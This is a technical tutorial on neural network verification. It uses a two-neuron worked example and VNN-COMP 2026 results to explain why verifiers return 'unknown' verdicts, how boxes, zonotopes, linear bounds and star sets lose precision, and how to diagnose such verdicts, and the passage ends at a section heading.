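# Unknown verdicts in neural network verification: coarse abstraction and how to refine it

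## What a neural network verifier computes and what its answers mean

Neural network verification tries to prove mathematically that a trained network behaves as required on every input in a given set. The set is usually infinite, so testing can cover only part of it. A verifier is a program that searches for such proofs and returns "proved", "violated" or "unknown". "Unknown" means that the analysis ended without determining whether the network meets the requirement.

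ACAS Xu is a family of 45 small neural networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. Researchers have used it as a test case for years. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how thirteen tools performed on 186 questions about these networks. One of the tools, SuperSimple, is a deliberately minimal baseline. It searches for an input that breaks the property, then computes bounds on the network's outputs, and returns "unknown" if those bounds do not prove the property. SuperSimple reached no verdict on the first of the 186 questions. The competition's winner, α,β-CROWN, proved the same property of the same network in 2.37 seconds.

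SuperSimple settled 92 of the 186 questions, proving 54 properties and finding violations of 38. Three other tools settled all 186 and found that 139 properties hold and 47 do not. So of the 94 questions that SuperSimple left open, 85 concerned true properties and 9 concerned false ones. Treating every unknown verdict as a sign of a violation would have been wrong about nine times out of ten, while treating them all as proofs would have meant accepting nine properties that the networks violate. True properties dominate the open questions at least partly because the search for violations ran first and had already settled most of the false ones.

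### Networks, properties and reachable sets

A feedforward network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input, a list of numbers x, by a matrix of weights A, adds a list of constants b and applies an activation function f. Its output, f(Ax + b), is the next layer's input. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a ReLU network as one in which every activation function is either the identity, which changes nothing, or ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which acts on each number separately. A ReLU neuron is either on, and passes its input through, or off, and outputs zero. As long as no neuron switches between on and off, the whole network is a linear function of its input plus a constant, so its nonlinearity comes only from the switching.

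A neural network can be hard to understand even when its parts are simple. Bollig gives two networks of identical shape, each with two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output. The first computes exactly the larger of its two inputs. The second has weights such as 0.33 and −0.1, and it is much less obvious what it computes. The input (3, 2) gives 3.049 and (4, 9) gives 9.026, which looks like a rough maximum, but (4, 93) gives 92.79, which is off by 0.21. We need verification, rather than a few more samples, to determine how far the output can stray from the larger input over a whole range of inputs.

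A verification question is about a fixed set of inputs. For an image classifier, this set is usually a box around one picture, in which each pixel may change by at most a small amount ε. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang et al., 2019) defines the classifier as robust on that box if the original class scores higher than every other class for every input in the box. For ACAS Xu, the input set is a range for each of five numbers that describe the state of the aircraft. The network returns five scores, and the lowest one determines the advisory.

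A property is a claim that every input in the set leads to an allowed output. For example, the ACAS Xu property labelled φ3 in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues) requires that the "clear of conflict" score is never the lowest over a certain range of aircraft states. Many things people want from a network can't be stated this way. Nobody can define mathematically which pictures show a dog, and Bollig remarks that anybody who could would probably not need the network. Much of the work on image classifiers therefore concerns robustness. A proof of robustness shows that the label does not change inside the box, but a person still has to judge whether the label is right.

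The reachable set, R, is the set of all outputs the network produces from the input set. Tran and colleagues define it layer by layer, applying the first layer to every point of the input set, the second layer to every point of the result, and so on to the last layer. The unsafe set, U, is the set of outputs that the property forbids. The property is true exactly when R and U have no point in common.

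### The two-neuron example

For a small enough network, R can be worked out by hand. Take

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with x₁ and x₂ both between −1 and 1.

There are two hidden neurons, each on or off, which makes four cases:

| First neuron | Second neuron | Output y | Largest value in this case |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 2x₁ | 2, at (1, 0) |
| on | off | x₁ + x₂ | 2, at (1, 1) |
| off | on | x₁ − x₂ | 2, at (1, −1) |
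| off | off | 0 | 0 |

The exact output range is 0 to 2. The output is a sum of two nonnegative terms, so it is never below 0, and it is at most 2 in every case. It also takes every value in between, because the input (t, 0) gives 2t for any t from 0 to 1.

Three claims about this network will recur. The claims y ≤ 3.5 and y ≤ 2.5 are both true, the first by a much larger margin. The claim y ≤ 1.9 is false, because the input (1, 0) gives y = 2.

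### From a computed set to a verdict

On larger networks, most verifiers at least start by computing an over-approximation, R̂, rather than R exactly. R̂ is certain to contain R and may contain more. Suppose some method gives the range 0 to 3 for the two-neuron example.

- For y ≤ 3.5, the unsafe set is everything above 3.5. R̂ contains no such value. Since R lies inside R̂, R contains none either, and the property is proved.
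- For y ≤ 2.5, R̂ contains the forbidden values between 2.5 and 3. The network never produces them, but nothing in R̂ marks them as unreachable. The verdict is unknown.
- For y ≤ 1.9, R̂ again overlaps the unsafe set, this time from 1.9 to 3. Part of that overlap, from 1.9 to 2, is real. Going by R̂ alone the situation looks just like the previous one, and the verdict is again unknown.

In symbols, R ⊆ R̂, so R̂ ∩ U = ∅ implies R ∩ U = ∅. The converse does not hold, because the points where R̂ meets U may all lie outside R.

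Tran and colleagues compared over-approximations with exact analysis on real networks and found cases where a property held but the result was unknown. For φ3 on one ACAS Xu network, a fast method based on zonotopes (symmetric shapes with flat sides) returned "unknown" after 0.08 seconds because the computed set reached into the unsafe region. A tighter over-approximation proved the property in 5.83 seconds. For φ2 on another network, all three over-approximations they tried returned "unknown", while exact analysis proved the property in 36.1 seconds on 90 processor cores.

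The same logic applies when the verifier computes a single number instead of a set. In the robustness problem of Salman and colleagues, that number is a lower bound on the smallest margin by which the original class beats any other class inside the box. If the bound is positive, the classifier is robust there, but a negative bound is inconclusive because the true margin may still be positive.

A "violated" verdict requires a concrete input from the input set for which the actual network gives a forbidden output. For y ≤ 1.9, the input (1, 0) is such a counterexample. A forbidden point in R̂ is not enough, because there may be no input that produces it. To enforce this rule, the competition's organisers run each submitted counterexample through the network themselves, ignore the output the tool reported, and require the input to lie inside the input set with no tolerance. When two tools contradict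 each other, the burden of proof falls on the one that reports a violation. An input whose output misses the forbidden region by at most 0.0001 still earns points, to allow for rounding, but it does not overturn another tool's proof.

The competition's verdict labels regularly confuse newcomers because its specification files describe a counterexample, not the property. To check whether y ≤ 2.5, one writes down the conditions −1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1, −1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1 and y > 2.5, and the tool looks for values that satisfy all of them. "Unsat", for unsatisfiable, means that no counterexample exists, so the property is proved. "Sat" means that a counterexample exists, so the property is violated, not that the network satisfied its requirement.

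### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if it never returns "proved" for a false property. It is complete if, given enough time, it decides every property correctly. An exact method such as Tran and colleagues' is both, while a method that relies on a single over-approximation is sound but not complete.

Such a method cannot avoid "unknown" altogether. Say that R̂ overlaps U and the search for a counterexample has found nothing. "Proved" might be false, and returning it anyway would give up soundness. "Violated" calls for an input that the tool does not have. Only "unknown" is left. The scoring of the competition reflects the same priorities: a correct verdict of either kind earns 10 points, an unknown earns nothing, and a wrong verdict costs 150. (Soundness on its own is cheap, of course. A program that printed "unknown" for every question would be perfectly sound and finish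 with a score of zero.)

It is important that the computed set contains all of R. SobolBox, another 2026 entrant, samples the network at many points and then uses optimisation to look for its extreme outputs. This gives an under-approximation, a set that may be smaller than R. If that set misses U, the search has found no violation, but one may still exist. Its developer therefore describes its "unsat" results as high-confidence but unsound. On ACAS Xu it settled 157 questions and got none wrong, but elsewhere in the competition the organisers marked two of its answers as incorrect.

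Soundness in this sense is a property of the mathematical method, and a program that implements a sound method can still give wrong answers. The organisers counted at least one answer from each of eight of the thirteen tools as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN was among the eight, with one such answer.

### Why not compute the exact answer?

We can generalize the table for the two-neuron example by going through every combination of on and off neurons and solving the linear problem that remains in each. But Tran and colleagues show that their exact method can need up to 2^N separate sets for a network with N neurons, which would be roughly 10^90 for the 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network.

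Most of those combinations never occur for a given input set, so the exact reachable set can have far fewer pieces than the formula gives. In one ACAS Xu case it had 421. But the exact method can still run out of memory or time. Tran and colleagues also tried to find the largest pixel change that five classifiers of handwritten digits tolerate. On the smallest, with 140 neurons, the exact method certified a change of 0.0058 and ran out of memory beyond that. On the other four, with 250 to 4,000 neurons, it hit the one-hour time limit. The over-approximate methods returned a certified value for all five.

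Complexity theory makes it unlikely that a cleverer exact algorithm could avoid the explosion for every network. The first step in the argument is to show that the search for a violation is in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers come with a certificate that a computer can check quickly. The obvious certificate is the violating input, which can be checked by running it through the network and looking at the output. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) accepts that the problem is in NP but finds flaws in the early proofs. This step needs care because inputs are real numbers and could in principle need very many digits. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) uses a safer certificate, one bit per ReLU neuron that records whether it is on or off. Fixing the bits leaves a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time, meaning time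 that grows only as a fixed power of the size of the problem.

Searching for a violation is also NP-complete, so it is as hard as any problem in NP. Verification is the opposite problem, deciding whether no violation exists, which makes it coNP-hard. No algorithm can decide every case in polynomial time unless P = NP, which few theorists expect. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, prove that verification remains hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, the same shape as the two-neuron example but with more inputs and neurons. It also remains hard for every input set that contains an open set, roughly any region with some thickness in all directions. The difficulty therefore comes from the ReLU layer, not from depth or an awkward choice of inputs. The paper also cites an earlier result that even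 approximating the answer in polynomial time is hard when the number of layers has no limit, so a fast over-approximation that is tight on every network is unlikely.

One of the competition's benchmarks uses random formulas from 3-SAT, a classic NP-complete problem. It encodes each formula as a ReLU network with one hidden layer, so that a counterexample exists exactly when some assignment of true and false makes the formula true. A verifier that was fast on all such networks could also solve 3-SAT quickly. Yet four of the tools settled all 100 instances correctly, with formulas of up to 100 variables. Hardness results concern the worst case, so they don't establish whether a particular property of a particular network is hard to verify.

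Salman and colleagues point out that many exact verifiers use relaxed, approximate bounds as a subroutine to save time, so the quality of the approximation matters even for a complete verifier.

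## How over-approximation loses precision

A verifier that over-approximates works through the network layer by layer. It can lose precision in a layer's affine step, which applies the weights and constants, and in its activation step. In the two-neuron example, the affine step computes z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂. The activation step then computes h₁ = max(0, z₁) and h₂ = max(0, z₂), and the output layer computes y = h₁ + h₂.

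To handle a ReLU neuron, the verifier first computes intermediate bounds, a lower limit l and an upper limit u on the neuron's input z. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always on, and if u ≤ 0, it is always off. The verifier loses no precision in either case. The loss comes from unstable neurons, where l < 0 < u. Both neurons in the example are unstable because z₁ and z₂ each range from −2 to 2.

### Boxes

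The simplest abstraction is a box, which has one interval per neuron. Pushing boxes through a network is called interval bound propagation. In the example, interval bound propagation gives a range of −2 to 2 for z₁ and z₂, and therefore 0 to 2 for h₁ and h₂ and 0 to 4 for y, although the true maximum of y is 2.

The loss happens when the two intervals are added, not in the ReLU step. If all we know about z is that it lies between −2 and 2, then 0 to 2 is exactly the right range for h. But h₁ reaches 2 only at the input (1, 1), and h₂ reaches 2 only at (1, −1). No input does both, but separate intervals contain no information about which values occur together. *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (Roth, 2021) similarly describes interval propagation as assuming a separate worst case in the previous layer for every neuron.

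Boxes lose precision this way even when no neuron is unstable. If the input set is reduced to x₁ between 0.5 and 1 and x₂ between −0.25 and 0.25, then z₁ and z₂ both lie between 0.25 and 1.25, so both neurons are always on and the network computes y = 2x₁, which ranges from 1 to 2. Boxes still give 0.5 to 2.5. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, note that every other relaxation they consider handles affine layers exactly, by keeping the equation that links a layer's inputs to its outputs.

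### Relaxing one unstable neuron

A verifier has to keep some of the relation between z and h to improve on boxes. The graph of a ReLU between l and u is flat from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then climbs to (u, u). A relaxation replaces this graph with a convex region (one with no dents or holes) that contains it. If the region also has straight sides, the whole problem becomes a linear program (maximise or minimise a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities), which computers solve efficiently.

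The smallest convex region that contains the bent line is the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Three inequalities describe it:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The last inequality bounds h from above by the line through the two ends of the graph. The triangle's base runs along h = 0 from z = l to z = 0, so its length is −l. The triangle's height is u, so its area is −lu/2. The largest vertical gap between the line and the ReLU is at z = 0, where the ReLU is 0 and the line is at −lu/(u − l). For l = −2 and u = 2, the inequality is h ≤ z/2 + 1, the area is 2 and the gap is 1.

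The area depends on the product of l and u, so a neuron whose input range barely crosses zero loses little precision. With l = −0.01 and u = 2, for example, the area is 0.01. Salman and colleagues call the triangle the optimal convex relaxation of a ReLU, but they stress that this applies to a single layer's activation constraint, not to the whole network.

### Star sets, zonotopes and linear bounds

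Star sets use the full triangle. Tran and colleagues define a star set as all points c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ, where the centre c and the vectors vᵢ are fixed and the coefficients αᵢ satisfy linear inequalities. An affine layer changes the centre and the vectors but not the inequalities, so it loses no precision. Each unstable ReLU adds the triangle's three inequalities and one coefficient, which represents h.

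In the two-neuron example, the linear program has the four variables x₁, x₂, h₁ and h₂. The inputs lie between −1 and 1, and each h obeys its own triangle. Maximising h₁ + h₂ under these constraints gives 3, and minimising it gives 0. The drawback is that the verifier must solve two linear programs for each neuron, to find l and u, and these programs grow as it moves through the network. In the worst case, a network with N neurons adds N variables and 3N inequalities.

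A zonotope avoids linear programs by using a more rigid shape. It expresses each neuron's value as a centre plus a weighted sum of noise terms ε₁, ε₂, …, each between −1 and 1. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes it as a list of such expressions that share their noise terms. Sharing the terms preserves the dependence between neurons. In the example, x₁ = ε₁ and x₂ = ε₂, so z₁ = ε₁ + ε₂ and z₂ = ε₁ − ε₂, and adding z₁ to z₂ correctly cancels ε₂.

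A zonotope is symmetric about its centre, so it cannot represent a triangle. The standard rule, set out in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026), encloses the ReLU in a band between two parallel lines:

λz ≤ h ≤ λz + 2μ.

The band fits most tightly when the slope is λ = u/(u − l) and the height is 2μ = −lu/(u − l). Its upper edge is then the top side of the triangle, but its lower edge cuts below the bent line. The band's width is u − l, so its area is −lu, twice that of the triangle. For the example, each unstable neuron becomes h = z/2 + 1/2 + ε/2 with a fresh noise term, and the output is

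y = ε₁ + 1 + ε₃/2 + ε₄/2,

which ranges from −1 to 3. The value −1 is plainly impossible for a sum of two nonnegative numbers. *Zonotopic Analysis* also shows the repair, which is to add two constraints that cut off the surplus parts of the band. But then the verifier needs linear programming again, and the result is close to a star set.

According to the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), zonotopes came from work on hybrid systems in 2005 and were applied to neural networks in 2018. Each unstable neuron adds a noise term to the zonotope, so tools sometimes merge or drop terms to stay fast, which loses more precision.

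CROWN and DeepPoly use linear bounds, and the competition's winner, α,β-CROWN, belongs to the same family. These methods keep exactly one linear upper bound and one linear lower bound for each neuron. The upper bound is again the top side of the triangle. The lower bound can be h ≥ 0 or h ≥ z, and the usual choice is whichever leaves the smaller region. Salman and colleagues show that forcing the upper and lower lines to have the same slope gives the zonotope rule, and that CROWN and DeepPoly drop this restriction.

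The bound on the output then comes from substituting backwards, from the output to the input:

y = h₁ + h₂ ≤ (z₁/2 + 1) + (z₂/2 + 1) = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The verifier inserts numbers only at the end, after x₂ has cancelled. If it had inserted z₁ ≤ 2 and z₂ ≤ 2 one step earlier, it would have got an upper bound of 4, the same as with boxes. When a neuron has a negative weight in the sum, the verifier uses its lower line instead of its upper line. With h ≥ 0 as the lower line, the output range is 0 to 3.

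| Abstraction | Region for one unstable neuron | Area for l = −2, u = 2 | Range of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | rectangle | 8 | 0 to 4 |
| Zonotope | band between parallel lines | 4 | −1 to 3 |
| Linear bounds, with h ≥ 0 | wedge between two lines | 4 | 0 to 3 |
| Star set | triangle | 2 | 0 to 3 |
| Exact analysis | the bent line itself | 0 | 0 to 2 |

So boxes leave y ≤ 3.5 unknown, but the other three abstractions prove it. All four leave both the true claim y ≤ 2.5 and the false claim y ≤ 1.9 unknown.

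### Is the smaller region always better?

The star set's triangle has half the area of the zonotope's band, but both give the same upper bound on y because they share the same upper line, and only that line determines the bound.

Other claims depend on the lower bound on h, such as y ≥ x₁, which is true for every input. Star sets prove it because h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z together imply h ≥ z/2, and z₁/2 + z₂/2 is x₁. Zonotopes also prove it, since z/2 is the lower edge of the band. Linear bounds with h ≥ 0 give only y ≥ 0, which is too weak when x₁ is positive, and those with h ≥ z give y ≥ 2x₁, which is too weak when x₁ is negative. A lower line of slope one half would prove the claim, and searching for such slopes automatically is a standard way to refine linear bounds.

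So either zonotopes or linear bounds can be more precise, depending on the claim. Even boxes are sometimes the most precise. Their lower bound on y is 0, while the zonotope's is −1 and the linear bound with h ≥ z gives −2. Each of these ranges contains every true output, so their overlap does too. A tool that runs both boxes and zonotopes can therefore report a range of 0 to 3.

The extra constraint in star sets improves precision on real networks. Tran and colleagues found that star sets proved many ACAS Xu properties that zonotopes and DeepPoly failed to prove, and certified larger pixel changes for the image classifiers. The two-neuron example shows little of this gain because it has only one layer of ReLUs, and the gain builds up over several layers.

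### Why the answer is 3 and not 2

Boxes overshoot the true maximum by 2, entirely because they lose the dependence between h₁ and h₂. Star sets keep the equations for z₁ and z₂ but still overshoot by 1 because they relax each ReLU separately.

At the input (1, 0), both z₁ and z₂ equal 1, and the network produces h₁ = h₂ = 1. The upper line allows 1.5 for each, for a total of 3. At (1, 1), the first neuron is at the end of its range, where the line is exact, but the second has z₂ = 0, where the gap is widest, so h₂ accounts for the whole excess. Handling just one of the two neurons exactly would therefore not lower the bound, since the other can still add a full unit of excess.

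The true pairs (h₁, h₂) fill the region where neither is negative and h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2. The triangles miss this region because each one constrains a single h and no inequality involves both. Mao and colleagues define single-neuron relaxations by this restriction. The region is already convex, so convexity does not cause the loss in this layer. Adding the joint constraint h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2 would give the exact answer here, though Mao and colleagues prove that even joint constraints can fail in deeper networks.

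Boxes lose the dependence between neurons in the affine step, while zonotopes, linear bounds and star sets carry it through that step and lose part of it at the ReLUs. Sorting abstractions into those that track dependence and those that don't is therefore a bit misleading. Jordan, Hayase and colleagues, in *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification*, draw a similar contrast between abstract domains such as zonotopes, which preserve some dependence between neurons, and certain optimisation-based verifiers that treat every neuron independently.

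### What later layers do to the error

Suppose we add another neuron to the network, v = ReLU(y − 2.5). Since y never exceeds 2, v is always 0.

With boxes, y − 2.5 ranges from −2.5 to 1.5, so v may be as large as 1.5. Star sets reduce both upper bounds to 0.5. Both methods still treat the neuron as unstable, although it is permanently dead. If the next layer multiplies v by 10, the upper bound becomes 15 for boxes and 5 for star sets, while the true value is still 0. Both methods therefore return "unknown" for the claim that this output stays below 4, even though the claim is true by a wide margin.

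The error does not grow at every step. For star sets, the excess was 1 at y, 0.5 at v, and 5 after the multiplication. If the new neuron had been ReLU(y − 3), star sets would have shown that it is always off, and the excess would have disappeared. With boxes, an excess of 1 would have remained. Roth describes the amplification of errors across layers as a risk, which seems accurate because large weights amplify the excess and stable neurons absorb it, so depth alone doesn't determine how large it becomes. The same issue arises at every time step when a network runs repeatedly on its own output.

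The new neuron also shows why intermediate bounds deserve separate attention. To save time, a verifier might take these bounds from boxes and use backward substitution only for the final bound. The box range for y − 2.5, from −2.5 to 1.5, gives the upper line v ≤ 0.375y. Substituting y ≤ x₁ + 2 ≤ 3 gives v ≤ 1.125. With the tighter range, from −2.5 to 0.5, the upper line is v ≤ y/6 and the bound is 0.5. The final step is the same in both cases, so the loose intermediate bound alone more than doubles the result. It also triples the area of the triangle, from 0.625 to 1.875. A loose bound enlarges the relaxation, which loosens the bounds on the next layer, and the effect repeats in later layers.

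Some practical methods take this shortcut. CROWN-IBP computes intermediate bounds with intervals and applies linear bounds only at the end. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) compares it with full CROWN on gated recurrent cells, which read a text step by step. At a distance of 64 or more along the sequence, interval bounds alone and CROWN-IBP certified none of the documents. Full CROWN, which also uses linear bounds for the intermediate steps, still certified a usable radius for every document at distance 64. CROWN took 160 to 181 seconds per bound.

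In another experiment in the same paper, an attacker may swap words for synonyms. CROWN-IBP certified between 9% and 48% of documents, while plain interval propagation certified between 38.5% and 59%. The CROWN-IBP implementation had looser intermediate boxes than the interval method, and its more sophisticated final step did not make up for them.

Computing the best possible intermediate bounds is often impractical. Roth points out that finding them exactly is as hard as the original verification problem. Even the relaxed version requires solving separate problems for each neuron's lower and upper bounds, and Salman and colleagues note that a practical network may have millions of neurons.

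### Wide input sets

A wider input set makes this worse because it widens the intermediate bounds from the first layer on. If l and u both double, the triangle's area quadruples and its largest vertical gap doubles. Stable neurons may also become unstable, and each one that does adds another relaxation.

The two-neuron network has no constant terms, so its outputs scale with its inputs. If both inputs range only from −0.5 to 0.5, the true maximum of y is 1, while star sets give an upper bound of 1.5 and boxes give 2. Every method now proves y ≤ 2.5. Precision also depends on where the input set lies. On the small set used earlier, with x₁ between 0.5 and 1 and x₂ between −0.25 and 0.25, neither neuron switches, so zonotopes, linear bounds and star sets are all exact.

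CROWN can lose certificates quickly as the allowed perturbation grows. In *Vertex-Softmax*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) tested it on small networks that tell handwritten zeros from ones, using only correctly classified images. When each pixel could change by up to 0.02, CROWN certified 73.8% of the images. It certified 20.3% at 0.03 and only 0.2% at 0.05. Its average lower bound on the classification margin fell from 1.9 to −8.3 to −74.5.

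Some of that decline could be real, since a network may well be less robust to larger changes. But a tighter method certified 26.0% of the images at 0.05, so at least that many of the properties were true, and CROWN returned unknown for nearly all of them. We can learn almost nothing about the network from a margin of −74.5.

### Sigmoid and tanh

Sigmoid and tanh are smooth, S-shaped activation functions. Unlike a ReLU, they are curved everywhere, so they have no stable case. Every neuron needs a relaxation, which adds some error, unless its input range is a single point.

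The recipe is otherwise much the same. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which applies zonotopes to language models, fits a line to the activation function and adds an interval that covers the approximation error. Choi, Ivashchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Reachability Analysis of Sigmoidal Neural Networks*, use two parallel lines when the input range includes both signs. The slope λ is the smaller of the function's slopes at l and u. One line starts at the left end of the graph and stays below it, and the other passes through the right end and stays above. For a function f, the vertical gap between them is

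f(u) − f(l) − λ(u − l).

For tanh, the gap is about 0.68 between −1 and 1 and about 0.14 between −0.5 and 0.5, so halving the range cuts the gap by a factor of about five. For a ReLU, the same change only halves the gap, from 0.5 to 0.25, because the kink at zero has the same shape at every scale. Narrower intermediate bounds therefore help even more with tanh than with ReLUs.

Star sets can keep up to four lines, while DeepPoly and CROWN keep two. Choi and colleagues tested the effect of the extra lines on image classifiers using RStar4, a hybrid method that keeps all four lines but finds its intermediate bounds by backward substitution instead of linear programming. It certified up to 40% more images than DeepPoly. Full star sets, which use the same four lines with linear programming throughout, certified up to 17% more images than RStar4 on the handwritten-digit networks, but were about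 51 times slower on average. A version that kept only each neuron's output range ran up to 3,528 times faster than star sets, but it certified just two cases on one small network for colour images.

### Attention

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, use an operation called attention, which none of the methods above were designed for. For each word, the network computes a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. It multiplies queries by keys to get scores, which the softmax function turns into positive weights that sum to 1. The output is the weighted average of the values. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) identifies the main difficulty as "cross-nonlinearity", meaning that attention multiplies or divides two uncertain quantities, while a feedforward network multiplies uncertain quantities only by fixed weights.

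Interval multiplication can lose precision when the factors depend on each other. If a query and a key both equal x, and x lies between −1 and 1, their product is x² and lies between 0 and 1. Interval multiplication gives a range of −1 to 1 because it treats the two factors as independent.

Linear bounds for a product qk are planes over the two inputs. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) show in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* that the standard plane from the 2020 work fits only one side of the surface. For q and k between −1 and 1, the upper plane is q − k + 1. It is exact at three of the four corners, but at q = 1, k = −1 it gives 3 when the true product is −1. A mirror-image plane, k − q + 1, is exact at that corner and off by 4 at the opposite one. Taking the smaller of the two planes at each point gives a much tighter bound, but that bound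 has a crease, and the computation needed to carry creased bounds through many layers grows exponentially. Liu and colleagues express the crease as a ReLU, since min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b), and then relax the ReLU with the usual tools. On most of 1,400 verification tasks with sentiment classifiers, this was more precise than the standard plane, though somewhat slower.

Softmax also has a dependence problem, because its outputs must sum to 1. Suppose softmax gives two words weights of 0.6 to 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.4, and both words have the value 5. The weighted average is then always 5. If we treat the weights as independent intervals, their sum can be anything from 0.7 to 1.3, so the output range becomes 3.5 to 6.5.

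Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi remove this loss by computing the exact minimum of the weighted average, given an interval for each score and a fixed coefficient for each word. They prove that the minimum always occurs with every score at one end of its interval. With K words there are 2^K such combinations, but only K + 1 of them can give the minimum. After the words are sorted by coefficient, those with the smallest coefficients take their highest scores and the rest take their lowest, so only the cutoff between the two groups has to be found. Using this step in place of the usual softmax relaxation raised the share of certified zero-or-one images at a pixel change of 0.03 from 20.3% to 77.8%.

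Because the minimum is exact, no method that uses only the score intervals and the coefficients can do better. Any remaining imprecision must come from information lost before the softmax step, such as how the scores move together or how they relate to the values. This loss can still be large. In a test on synthetic attention layers with 128 words, the exact method certified nothing. Its lower bound on the margin averaged −0.53, while the strongest attacks found left an average margin of about +0.01. Those attacks may not have been the worst possible, so the true loss could be somewhat smaller than this gap.

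Depth also affects precision in transformers. In *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tightened the linear bounds used for attention and verified many instances that earlier methods could not. The output ranges narrowed most on the deeper networks, as one would expect if each layer starts from the previous layer's over-approximation.

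## Finding out why the verdict is unknown

An unknown verdict may be due to a false property, a coarse abstraction, or a tool failure before any analysis began. Diagnosis works best when it starts with the quickest checks. NNV, a star-set verifier in the 2026 competition, follows a similar order. According to Ladner and colleagues, it first samples inputs in search of a violation, then tries a fast over-approximation, then a tighter one, and finally exact analysis.

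### Step 1: Check how the run ended

If the tool finished but its bounds were too loose, rerunning it with a longer time limit won't help, because a single pass of CROWN or star sets gives the same bounds every time.

If the run hit its time limit, the verifier may only need more time. The verifier PyRAT took 98.4 seconds of its 100-second limit to prove one property in TinyImageNet, an image-classification benchmark. On a slightly slower machine, it would have timed out. Another verifier, NNV, proved the same property in 33.1 seconds.

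A memory failure means the abstraction grew too large, so a more precise one would probably fail too. An unsupported operation means no analysis took place. Bright, another entrant, handles only fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks, and SobolBox returns "unknown" for any network with more than 21,201 inputs. Reading the tool's log is useful because the competition's tables print the same dash for all these outcomes.

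They also all score zero. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so guessing raises a tool's score only if more than 15 in 16 guesses are right. Answering "proved" to all 94 ACAS Xu questions that SuperSimple left open would have earned 850 points for correct answers and lost 1,350 for wrong ones.

The penalty left NeuralSAT with −3,270 points on safeNLP, a benchmark of sentence classifiers for chatbots. NeuralSAT answered 963 questions correctly, but the organisers marked another 86 answers as incorrect. NNV answered only 899 correctly but made no errors, and scored 8,990.

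VNN-COMP's scoring rewards a tool for returning "unknown" when in doubt, but not for explaining why. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the organisers also dropped the time bonus that year, so a tool loses no points by running up to the time limit.

### Step 2: Search for a real violation

A violation shows that the property is false, and looking for one is often much faster than looking for a proof. On TinyImageNet, SuperSimple usually found its violations in under three seconds, while most of α,β-CROWN's proofs took about 20 seconds or more.

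The simplest search runs the network on random inputs. In the two-neuron example, about 2.6% of the input square violates y ≤ 1.9, so a hundred random inputs will probably include a counterexample. For the claim y ≤ 1.999, which is also false, the share drops to about one input in 4,000.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, uses the network's slopes instead. It starts at a random input and computes, for each input number, whether raising or lowering it brings the output closer to a violation. It then moves every number one small step in the direction that does. If a step leaves the input set, PGD moves the point back to the nearest allowed one, which is the "projection" in the name. After a fixed number of steps, it starts again from another random input.

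Suppose PGD starts at (0.2, 0.1) and takes steps of 0.25. Both neurons are active at that point, so y = 2x₁ and the search only needs to change x₁. It moves x₁ to 0.45, 0.7, 0.95 and then 1.2, which it clips to 1. After these four steps the output is 2, which refutes both y ≤ 1.9 and y ≤ 1.999.

PGD cannot move from (−0.5, 0.2). Both neurons are off and y is 0 all around that point, so every slope is zero. The same happens in a quarter of the input square, which is why PGD needs restarts. With ten random starts, the chance that all of them get stuck is about one in a million.

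In the 2026 competition, SuperSimple's PGD found all 662 violations in safeNLP, whose networks have 30 inputs. SobolBox, which treats the network as a black box and so doesn't use its gradients, found 203. NNV's search found 645, but on the CIFAR-100 benchmark, whose image classifiers have 3,072 inputs, it found only 12 violations, while SuperSimple found 33.

PGD isn't always the best search, though. One power-grid benchmark has properties tuned to make a simple PGD attack fail. SuperSimple found no violations in it, while SobolBox and NNV each found three and α,β-CROWN found six, so it makes sense to try more than one kind of search.

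Even a very long search that finds no violation does not prove that none exists. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained networks to have violations that attacks miss. They chose 260 points near the edges of their input boxes and trained the networks to misclassify each one by a small margin, while correctly classifying any other inputs that an attack found. They then ran PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps, as well as AutoAttack, which combines several attack methods. These attacks missed 206 of the planted violations.

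The attacks failed because the violating regions are tiny, not because there were too many directions to search, since these networks have only 10 to 75 inputs. In the two networks where Zhou and colleagues measured this, the planted points lay on average less than 0.001 from correctly classified inputs, although each input number could change by 0.2 or 0.5. Ordinary training isn't designed to produce such regions, so they are presumably rarer in other networks.

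The 2026 competition included 60 questions inspired by this work. SuperSimple found no violations, while α,β-CROWN found 45, each in 20 to 113 seconds.

### Step 3: Run the abstraction's worst case through the network

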